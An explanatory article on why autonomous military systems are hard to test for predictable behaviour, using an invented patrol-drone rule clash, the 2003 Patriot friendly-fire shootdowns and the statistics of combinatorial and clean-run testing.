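# Testing autonomous military systems for predictable behaviour

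## What it means to test a machine for predictable behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in the physical world without continuous human control. A drone that plans its own route around a storm is autonomous, unlike one that a pilot steers by radio. Armed forces already use simple versions, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical study by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Almost all such weapons worked under a human supervisor, in places such as the open sea where few civilians were at risk.

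Developers now want machines that travel further from their operators and handle more varied situations. An officer who sends out such a machine may be unable to correct it, so needs to know beforehand what it will do. Testing is the main way to find out. Autonomous systems are harder to test than ordinary vehicles because they run in a loop: sensors take in information, software processes it, the machine acts, and the action changes what the sensors pick up next. In an ordinary vehicle, the driver handles situations the designers did not plan for. Without a driver, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards designers and testers, as the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out.

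### The vocabulary of testing

The autonomous envelope is the set of actions a system may take without asking a human, and the conditions under which it may take them. A patrol boat, for instance, might steer and change speed on its own inside a marked area in daylight, but have to contact its operator before leaving that area.

Verification means checking that a system matches its specification. If the specification requires a supply vehicle to stop within 15 metres, engineers can verify that with a tape measure. Validation means checking that the system, or a model of it, serves its intended purpose in the real world. The same vehicle may stop within 15 metres every time and still be useless in a convoy whose vehicles drive 10 metres apart. A machine passes verification but fails validation when its specification leaves something out, as specifications for autonomous systems often do. According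 to the Department of Defense, the field's main difficulties include requirements that are too broad, too narrow, incomplete or impossible to test.

Developmental testing takes place during design and construction, to find faults and check that the system meets its requirements. For example, engineers might run a vehicle's braking software at a series of speeds. In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions to learn whether it works in its military role. Ordinary drivers might take the same vehicle on a night supply run in the rain. US policy on autonomous weapons requires both kinds of testing.

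An enemy can jam or spoof the signals a machine relies on. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, as when a transmitter on a truck blocks satellite navigation across a valley. Spoofing sends false signals that a receiver accepts as true, as when a counterfeit satellite signal causes a boat's computer to calculate a position several kilometres from the real one. Software can often detect that a signal has vanished, but a good spoof may leave no sign that anything is wrong.

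Cameras can be tricked in similar ways. The ICRC cites an experiment in which a few small stickers on a stop sign caused image-recognition software to classify it as a speed limit sign. Most people on a city street aren't trying to fool self-driving cars, but a military user has to assume that the enemy is always trying to fool the system.

### Deterministic, reliable, predictable

A machine can have any one of these three properties without the others. People often treat the three words as near-synonyms, and much confusion about testing comes from taking evidence for one property as evidence for another.

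A system is deterministic if the same starting state and the same sequence of inputs always produce the same behaviour. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey of how computer scientists represent time, contrasts this with a nondeterministic system, which can move from the same state to different next states on the same input. Determinism helps testers because they can replay a failure exactly, but it does not guarantee that anyone can forecast the behaviour. Garland, James and Bradley (2013), in *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, studied the memory and processor loads of programs running on ordinary computers, which are deterministic machines. The loads of some simple programs were easy to forecast, but those of gcc, a large program that translates source code into machine instructions, were not. The researchers conjectured that complexity alone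 can make a forecasting model fail. They studied computer workloads, which are very different from weapons. A machine in the field is also harder to forecast because nobody knows its inputs in advance, a problem their study did not face.

Reliability describes how often a system fails, but a failure rate means little unless the task and user are specified. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an essay on the ethics of such systems, proposes asking whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user, rather than simply whether it is reliable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes reliability from predictability, noting that failures can be foreseeable. For example, a battery that always dies below minus 20 degrees is unreliable in an Arctic winter, but soldiers who have carried one can predict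 when it will fail.

A system is predictable if its users can correctly expect what it will do in the conditions it will meet. The ICRC distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowledge of the process by which the system works, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowledge of the outcome. Its plainest example is the anti-personnel landmine. The mechanism is well understood, and a mine may reliably go off whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The same is true of a loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, that circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then dives on it. Its user may know exactly which signal triggers it but not which radar it will strike or whether civilians live nearby.

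Diplomats had been debating predictable weapons for years, but there was still "significant ambiguity" about what the word meant, according to *Mystery Machines* (2020), a study announcement by UNIDIR, the United Nations' research institute on disarmament. In the study, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) set out to clear this up, and found that predictability is not static and cannot be measured on one universal scale. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) explain that this is because how well operators can anticipate a system depends partly on things outside it, including the surroundings and the operators' own capacity to understand it.

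Predictability is different from technical performance. A laboratory can measure how often a drone's software recognises a tank in a set of photographs, but a commander cannot rely on that figure over a battlefield full of smoke, burnt-out hulls and inflatable decoys, even though the software has not changed. UNIDIR (2021) drew the same conclusion in a study of data problems. An autonomous system needs data that match those used in its development and testing, and such data are difficult to collect in a harsh, changing and hostile environment.

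The ICRC accepts that every autonomous system is unpredictable to some degree, because events in its surroundings trigger its actions. The word "predictable" is still useful, because the degree varies a great deal and people can change it. Engineers find it much easier to make an aircraft autopilot predictable than a self-driving car, largely because the sky is simpler than a street. Limits on a system's task, area and hours of operation also reduce the variety of situations it can run into, which is the practical reason for having an autonomous envelope.

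### A drone with ten rules

A small invented case shows how fixed rules can produce a surprise. A camera drone guards a supply depot under these rules:

1. On the start command, climb to 40 metres.
2. Fly the patrol route along the fence.
3. If the camera detects a person at the fence, circle and send pictures.
4. After five minutes of circling, resume the route.
5. Stay within 100 metres of the fence.
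6. If the wind exceeds 12 metres per second, return to the landing pad.
7. If the battery falls below 25 per cent, return to the landing pad.
8. On reaching the pad, descend, land and switch off.
9. If a person comes within 20 metres, back away until the gap is 20 metres again. This overrides rules 1 to 8.
10. If the battery falls below 5 per cent, land at once on whatever lies below. This overrides everything.

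The testers try each rule. They run the battery down, and the drone returns and lands. They walk towards it in an open field, and it backs away. Throughout the landing trials, they stand behind a safety line 50 metres from the pad.

On the first day of real use, the owner waits beside the pad to collect the drone. When the battery reaches 25 per cent, rule 7 makes the drone return. As it descends, it comes within 20 metres of the owner, and rule 9 makes it move away. The owner steps aside, but not far enough, and the drone hovers 20 metres away. The owner walks over to grab it, and it retreats at walking pace. This continues until the battery reaches 5 per cent, when rule 10 makes the drone land, and it comes down in the depot's fire pond.

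No part of the drone broke, and it obeyed all ten rules. It is also deterministic, because anyone who repeated the day exactly would get the same result. The owner still could not foresee what it would do, because the testers' safety line had prevented rules 8 and 9 from ever applying together in a test.

Ten rules make 45 pairs, and a team could examine all of them. But a pair may clash only in certain wind, at a certain battery level or with people standing in certain places, and there are soon too many possible conditions for any test programme to cover. Fixing a clash can also cause new problems. If the designers switch off rule 9 above the pad, the drone may land on someone, but if they leave it on, an intruder who has worked out the rule can keep the drone from landing by standing there. Spazian and colleagues describe the general problem as one of hidden interactions, within a system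 or between it and other systems, and add that technical remedies may bring new risks.

The owner of this drone can at least read its rules. Much current software relies on machine learning, in which a program derives a model from example data and no engineer writes the rules down. With such a component, there may be no list of rules to check for a clash.

### The kinds of test, in order of realism

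Software simulation is the least realistic kind of test, because the machine, the terrain, the weather and the enemy all exist inside a computer. But it can run faster than real time and cover very large numbers of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense advises testers to run the machine's actual software in the simulator where they can, and to use simulation to complement live testing, never to replace it. The ICRC is more pessimistic. It argues that the builders of an accurate simulation must already know all the critical scenarios and how to recreate them, and that checking the simulation's accuracy can itself become an endless task. In the depot case, a simulator whose builders did not think of an owner beside the pad would have missed the fault even after millions of flights.

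The next step is a bench test in which a simulator feeds artificial data to the drone's own computer, perhaps with its real sensors and motors attached. This mainly adds realistic timing. A decision that takes a few milliseconds on a developer's workstation may take far longer on a small, hot processor, and the drone moves closer to the obstacle during the delay.

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real people using real equipment (live), real people using simulated equipment (virtual), and simulated people using simulated equipment (constructive) in one exercise. A real drone might fly over an empty range while its software receives radar tracks of a fighter, flown by a pilot in a simulator, and of twenty missile launchers that exist only as code. The method adds scale and human reactions with little danger. The Department of Defense recommends starting with mostly constructive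 elements and adding live ones as the system matures. Connecting the parts is technically difficult, and the simulated portion is limited by what its builders know.

An open-air trial tests the whole machine in real weather over real ground. It exposes the machine to conditions that a simulator may leave out, such as dust on the lens, low sun and radio echoes off a hillside. Testers can also check the simulator by flying the same mission in it and in the open air, then comparing both the average result and the spread. However, open-air trials are expensive, safety rules restrict them, and the enemy is played by colleagues rather than a real adversary.

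In combat, a machine faces a real enemy, who searches for weaknesses and changes methods after finding one. Combat also shows how people actually use the machine. Designers intended the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for static targets such as buildings, but crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Users may also find uses for an autonomous system that its testers did not have in mind. Combat is limited as evidence, however, because nobody controls the conditions or can repeat them, and a machine that fails may be lost at sea before anyone can examine it.

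The more realistic a type of test is, the fewer of those tests can usually be run. The Department of Defense treats realism and quantity as separate requirements, so each test must be realistic enough and there must be enough different tests. Repeating one flight a hundred times shows how much the results vary in that one condition, but very little about any other. In practice, confidence in a system therefore tends to rest on many simulated runs and a few real ones. It also depends on an argument, usually the weakest part of the case, that the simulator can be trusted where no real run has checked it.

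A system can also pass its tests for the wrong reasons. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle whose vision software has learned to stop at a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. On a test track where the only red things are stop signs, that vehicle would stop correctly every time. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, raises the legal question of whether acceptable answers in tests can justify using a system in operations when it may be reaching them for bad reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He notes that a lawyer reviewing a new weapon has to consider only its intended circumstances of use. Those circumstances are far from clear for a machine meant to cope with situations that nobody listed.

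Anyone who applies a test result to a new situation assumes that the situation resembles the tested ones in every respect that affects the machine. The depot's testers unknowingly made that assumption about where people would stand. What, then, can testers justifiably expect from a machine in untested conditions after it passes a test?

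## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system entered service in the early 1980s. By the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, it had been tested and upgraded for two decades and used in one earlier war. In the first two weeks of the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar, mistaking it for an enemy one.

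Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. US units carried out only 11 engagements in total, and the other two, 18 per cent of the total, destroyed friendly aircraft. These figures come from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for matching equipment to soldiers. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had investigated the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of air defence.

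### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van from which a small crew controls the firing. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar keeps a track of each object it follows, which is a running record of the object's position and movement. Software compares the track with stored criteria and classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so a crew that sees one approaching has to assume that its own radar is the target.

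One criterion is the reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends a radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where far more objects can be mistaken for a missile, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time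 for people to handle each step. Hawley's main criticism is that once the mode was on, the crew had few points at which they could influence a decision to fire.

### The three incidents

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British board of inquiry's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in Britain), the Tornado was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their IFF challenge got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died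 instantly.

The board listed eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough that a jet coming in to land could match them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The battery could not fall back on a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes for it.

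The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board judged that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

The crew could also have waited. The board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley puts the time at under ten seconds. The crew would bear less blame if they had only ten seconds, because they could have done little more than accept the classification on the screen, without time to call the neighbouring battery as they could have in a minute. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that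 the crew had followed their procedures and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The second incident happened on 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf. A Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as hostile. The Defense Science Board mentions only the pilot's mistaken belief that the battery was an enemy missile site.

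By then, pilots were treating Patriot as a danger. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy named it as one of his top concerns in his last email home. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed White near Karbala as he was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's explanation that several crews had confirmed one another's mistake. One battery took the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which recorded its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But the second report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries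 with the same type of radar and software can easily make the same error for the same reason.

Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode but nothing would fire until someone had double-checked. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

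The two accounts differ on whether the radar misread a real aircraft or reported a target in empty sky, and on whether headquarters meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the precaution that followed the first accident helped to cause the second. As with the depot drone's rules, each instruction made sense alone, but together they turned an order to get ready into an order to shoot.

### What earlier tests had shown, and what they had left out

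The most obvious new condition was the amount of friendly air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to these conditions.

How far a crew can trust an alarm depends on the mix of traffic, as a hypothetical error rate shows. Suppose the software wrongly labels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile and recognises every real missile. In an attack by 100 missiles with 100 friendly aircraft nearby, practically every missile label is correct, and a crew is right to fire at once. Over Iraq, the same software would produce about four false labels alongside nine true ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. A crew there could not safely assume that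 an alarm meant a missile, even though the software's error rate was the same.

The United States also deployed up to 40 batteries and four allies another 22, far more than usual. The Defense Science Board estimated that so many radars watching so many flights produced millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, enough for even a very rare failure to cause deaths. Units improvised ways to combine their defences with those of other Patriot battalions, according to the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper. Patriot crews in different countries also failed to tell one another about the anomalies they saw, so a crew puzzled by a strange track could not learn that others had seen similar ones.

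Other problems were known before the war. The encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive said that one cause was too many IFF challenges at once, which had overloaded aircraft transponders. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the magazine that joint tests had exposed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft as far back as the early 1990s. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000.

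The Army had already seen failed identification, poor communications and misclassified aircraft. The published accounts describe no pre-war test that combined these problems with dense friendly traffic, dozens of batteries, false tracks and a crew cut off from the wider air picture. The Tornado's crew died because several of these conditions occurred together. The battery would have held its fire if the aircraft's transponder had worked, and the transponder's failure would have mattered less with better communications.

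### Trust in automation

Tests of the equipment also don't measure how much its users will trust it. Patriot's developers knew that the software sometimes misclassified tracks and assumed that operators would compensate. Hawley found that nobody had tested that assumption.

Suppose the Patriot's software labels a fraction p of friendly flights as missiles, and the crew catches a fraction c of those errors. The crew then fires on a fraction p × (1 − c) of friendly flights. If p is one in 10,000 and the crew catches 99 errors in 100, they fire on one friendly flight in a million. If they accept every label, they fire on one in 10,000, a hundred times as many with the same equipment. Testing the radar and software measures p, but measuring c requires a test with realistic crews under realistic time pressure.

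The crews' training gave good reason to expect c to be low. The British board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. According to Hawley, the Army's own board criticised the training as "rote drills". A crew could master every drill without having to decide whether the software was wrong. Psychologists call the resulting habit automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations.

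Boredom makes it worse. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for rare events, and a system that is usually right gives them little reason to keep checking. A lower p in the formula can therefore lead to a lower c. Hawley believes something similar happened after 1991, when Patriot's apparent success against Scuds left the Army complacent. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

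Hawley says he warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992, and that an officer on the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The Defense Science Board independently reached a similar diagnosis, finding that operators had learned to trust the software and needed more control over what it did.

Army testers had tended to overlook the problem because their rules treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's performance. They often assessed soldiers' performance with questionnaires. Hawley points out that operators new to a system do not know what they are missing, so a questionnaire is a poor way to find out whether they trust the system too much.

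### Procedure, training or testing?

Much of the evidence points to procedure and training rather than testing. The Army's information paper listed training and poor compatibility between different forces' systems as possible contributors, and reported that soldiers knew little about the data tables that shaped how Patriot operated. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators in the F/A-18 case found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The Army's board thought the tactical director had enough information to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand, but Central Command disciplined nobody. On this view, the equipment had known weaknesses, as all equipment does, and competent crews with sound procedures would have coped.

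The Tornado shootdown is hard to fit into that view. Two inquiries agreed that the Patriot crew followed its procedures. If a crew can obey every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft, the rules are faulty, and a test that applies them to a friendly aircraft can reveal this. Operational testing, which involves typical users, should also detect poor training. Hawley writes in *Controlling armed robots*, a letter to the *Armed Forces Journal*, that the core problem was the software's inability to handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and that inadequate training made it worse.

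Better testing would probably have helped most with the Tornado. Testers could have switched off a jet's transponder, flown it down a normal landing approach towards a battery with its launchers disabled, and watched how the software labelled it and what the crew did. One afternoon of such flights might have exposed both the software's broad criteria and the crew's readiness to believe its labels. Flying more aircraft past a battery without these conditions would have achieved little. Patriot shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, and at that rate 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a one-in-twenty chance of a shootdown.

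The F/A-18 shootdown would have been harder to prevent through testing. No pre-war test could have covered a launcher procedure that commanders invented during the war, though a rehearsal in a simulator might have shown what "ready" meant in automatic mode. To reproduce the false track, testers would have needed to know about the interference and perhaps to gather many radars in one place.

The strongest argument against blaming the tests is that the Army had failed to act on their results. Reports had described misclassified tracks and unreliable IFF for years. One reason, according to Hawley, is that evaluators could report poor training to the commands in charge but could not require a response. When a test exposed an equipment fault, the manager responsible had to produce a plan to fix it.

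### What changed afterwards

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. The restriction protected pilots, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley considers Patriot to have been effectively out of action. Fortunately, no more enemy missiles came. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

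The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended an in-flight IFF check after every take-off, and a cockpit warning on the Tornado for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these and the board's other recommendations by May 2004. In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of the air picture and more control for operators.

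The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before Patriot fires. This replaced the improvised practice of leaving launchers on standby, as Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Instructors added cases like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to question the system's labels. But the Army did not lengthen the training much, and it kept moving people on before they became experts.

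A consent button raises c only if the person pressing it has the time, information and skill to disagree. An operational test of new Patriot software in 2006 suggested that this remained a problem. The Army had designed the software to correct faults found in Iraq, but its crews arrived poorly prepared, and Hawley wrote that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Testers scripted some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the results a poorer guide to combat. The evaluators were also under heavy pressure to approve the software and leave the problems until later. In 2017, Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced something they had not trained for.

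## Why the possible conditions cannot all be tested

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that testers cannot try every situation an advanced autonomous system might meet. They wrote the study, Paper P-9116, for the Pentagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation. Because testers cannot try everything, they have to foresee which situations might cause a failure. A few flights past a Patriot battery might have shown why it would shoot down the Tornado, but somebody would have had to think of making those flights.

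The state space is all the combinations of inputs, internal memory and surroundings that a system could be in. They claim that it is too large to test exhaustively and too irregular for ordinary statistical sampling to guarantee adequate coverage. Size alone would not rule out sampling, since a pollster can estimate the opinions of 50 million voters by questioning roughly a thousand of them, and would need hardly any more for 500 million. But the pollster can draw names at random from a list of voters, and is asking about opinions that many people hold. Testers of an autonomous machine have no list of the situations it will meet, and they are looking for failures that may occur in very few of them.

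Some machines that make decisions are easy to test. Anti-lock brakes decide whether to pump by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold. If a brake controller responds only to wheel slip and road speed, and engineers divide each into 100 levels, there are 10,000 combinations, which a test rig could run through in under three hours at one a second. Sparrow and colleagues say ordinary testing works for such systems because so few quantities affect the decision. As carmakers add sensors and let the software steer as well as brake, the number of combinations grows until nobody can test them all.

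### Counting the combinations

Suppose 20 conditions affect a patrol drone, such as wind, rain, light and the number of people nearby, and testers divide each into four levels. That gives 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all at one per second, without stopping, would take about 35,000 years.

Twenty conditions is a modest number. The Department of Defense names ten for the weather alone, including humidity and the angle of the sun, and others for terrain, bystanders, friendly units and the enemy. Its 2025 guidebook says that the total number of combinations could easily be in the billions to trillions. Some combinations can't occur, such as heavy snow in 40-degree heat, but even if 99 per cent of the drone's combinations were impossible, testing the rest would still take about 350 years.

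Simulation helps much more. The Department of Defense says that simulators can examine trillions of scenarios. An army with a million simulators, each running one test a second, could finish the drone's 1.1 trillion combinations in 13 days. However, this advantage disappears quickly as the problem grows:

| Conditions and levels | Combinations | One test a second | A million tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
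| 20 conditions, 2 levels each | 1 million | 12 days | 1 second |
| 20 conditions, 4 levels each | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years | 13 days |
| 21 conditions, 4 levels each | 4.4 trillion | 139,000 years | 51 days |
| 20 conditions, 5 levels each | 95 trillion | 3 million years | 3 years |
| 30 conditions, 4 levels each | 1.2 million trillion | 37 billion years | 37,000 years |

Each added condition multiplies the work by four, so ten more multiply it by about a million and cancel out the gain from using a million simulators. Reducing the number of levels cuts the work, as the first row shows. If the drone's autonomous envelope allowed it to act alone in only two of the four levels of each condition, a single simulator could test every combination in 12 days.

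The table covers conditions at a single moment, but an autonomous machine makes a series of choices. If it picks one of five actions at each of ten moments, it can follow 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, different courses from each starting point. Because the machine has memory, the same camera image may lead to different actions depending on what it saw a minute earlier. Adding a second drone with 20 conditions of its own squares the number of combinations. Sparrow and colleagues add that the state space grows even faster when people and machines share the work of perceiving and deciding.

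Machines that continue learning after they enter service are even harder to test, because testers can't predict which states they might reach. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross a brown field. Results from tests done before it got stuck would not reflect this change.

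### Testing pairs and triples

Testers can often skip most combinations, because many faults appear whenever two particular conditions coincide, whatever the other 18 are. The depot drone's fault occurred whenever a drone was coming in to land and a person was near the pad. In combinatorial testing, engineers choose a small set of tests in which every pair of levels, or every triple, occurs at least once.

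The method saves so much work because one test covers many pairs at once. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 3,040 combinations to cover. A single test sets all 20 conditions, so it covers 190 of these combinations, one from each pair.

Even random tests cover the pairs quickly. A random test misses any given pair of values with probability 15/16, so after 125 tests the expected number still uncovered is 3,040 × (15/16)¹²⁵, or about 0.95. Since this average is below one, at least one set of 125 tests must cover every pair, and specialised software can find sets of a few dozen that do so. By the same calculation, 712 tests are enough to cover every triple and about 77,000 to cover every group of six, still far fewer than the 1.1 trillion possible combinations.

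Running fewer tests is enough only if no fault needs a larger combination of conditions than the tests are designed to cover. The Tornado shootdown involved at least four conditions: the landing approach, the silent transponder, the missing backup codes and the battery's poor link to headquarters. Tests covering every combination of three conditions might never include all four together. They would still have been useful, because a silent transponder on a landing approach should have been enough to produce the false label.

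Testers must also list the right conditions and choose sensible values to test for each. Covering every pair would not have helped the depot's testers, because they had not listed where people might stand. If testers try wind at 5 and 10 metres per second, they may miss a fault that occurs only between 7 and 8. A list of conditions also leaves out the order in which they arise, which matters for a machine with a memory.

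### Physical and decision envelopes

Aircraft testers have always faced an unlimited number of conditions, since an aircraft can fly at any speed between its minimum and maximum. They explore its physical envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loads it can safely handle, by moving outwards in small steps. They can skip most points because physical laws relate the results at one point to those at others. If a wing bends 30 centimetres at 300 knots and 40 at 350, engineers can make a good estimate for 325.

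Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers of autonomous systems must explore a decision envelope rather than a physical one. The decision envelope is the range of situations in which the software has to choose, together with what it chooses in each. (It differs from the autonomous envelope, which is what people allow the machine to do.) Suppose a drone scores two routes around a hill at 50.1 and 49.9 and takes the one with the higher score. A slight change in the wind reverses the scores, and the drone comes out on the far side of the hill, several kilometres from where its user is waiting. Its speed, height and load stay normal throughout, so a test of the physical envelope would find nothing wrong.

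Simulators for the two purposes also need different kinds of accuracy. Sparrow and colleagues say that a crude weather model may be good enough for studying decisions, as long as the software receives data in exactly the format its real sensors would supply.

One reply is that similar situations usually produce the same behaviour. A drone that avoids a pylon at noon will almost certainly avoid it at five past. Statisticians rely on this regularity in design of experiments, a method of choosing a few test points and fitting a formula that estimates the results between them. If each of the drone's 20 conditions had a separate effect, the formula would need only 61 numbers, with one for the baseline and three for each condition. Allowing every pair of conditions to interact would raise this to 1,771, which testers could estimate from a few thousand tests.

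US regulations require such methods in testing military systems, and the methods yield more information from each test. But they depend on the assumption that the formula has the right shape, and in particular that it includes every important interaction. Sparrow and colleagues do not expect this assumption to hold for software whose response can change abruptly.

People are also poor judges of which situations the software will treat as similar, as the experiment with stickers on a stop sign showed. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a later study from the same institute, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) conclude that testers can't infer how a black box, a system whose reasoning they cannot inspect, will behave in untested situations. On this view, testers can assume that the system will behave alike in similar situations only once they know how it decides.

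### Searching for failures automatically

Testers can have a program search for problems instead of spreading tests evenly. The program uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. One such program, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, concentrates on regions where a small change in the inputs causes a large change in the machine's behaviour.

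Suppose a boat turns left when an obstacle is at one end of a 1,000-metre line and right when it is at the other. Testing every metre to find where the decision changes would take about 1,000 runs. A program that always tests the midpoint of the stretch still in question needs only ten, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 metres to about one. It can then use the remaining runs to test close to the boundary, where the boat may hesitate or turn too late.

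However, the search relies on neighbouring results to show where to look next, so it can miss a small pocket of abnormal behaviour if the boat behaves normally everywhere else. The halving method would also miss a second boundary on the same line. Sparrow and colleagues say that no general theory can predict which inputs will trigger behaviour that the designers never intended, or how large those regions are, so nobody knows how easy they are to find. The Department of Defense adds that the method needs sufficiently representative models, since a search through a faulty simulator may find only the simulator's errors.

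A search for failures cannot show how often the machine fails in use. If a program finds 50 failures in 1,000 runs, the failure rate in service is probably not 5 per cent, because the program looked for conditions that cause failure. If it finds none, that is encouraging, but testers still can't treat the runs as a random sample. Estimating a failure rate requires random trials, and very many of them if failures are rare.

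### How much a run of clean tests can establish

If a machine fails in a fraction p of independent trials, each drawn at random from the conditions of actual use, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trials, the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small p, that value is very close to 3/n, which statisticians sometimes call the rule of three.

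After 300 flights without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they need about three million flights without a failure, which would take more than 800 years at ten a day. If one flight fails, they need about 4.7 million flights in total. Showing that Patriot's software mislabelled fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 flights without a mistake, almost as many as the coalition flew in the whole war.

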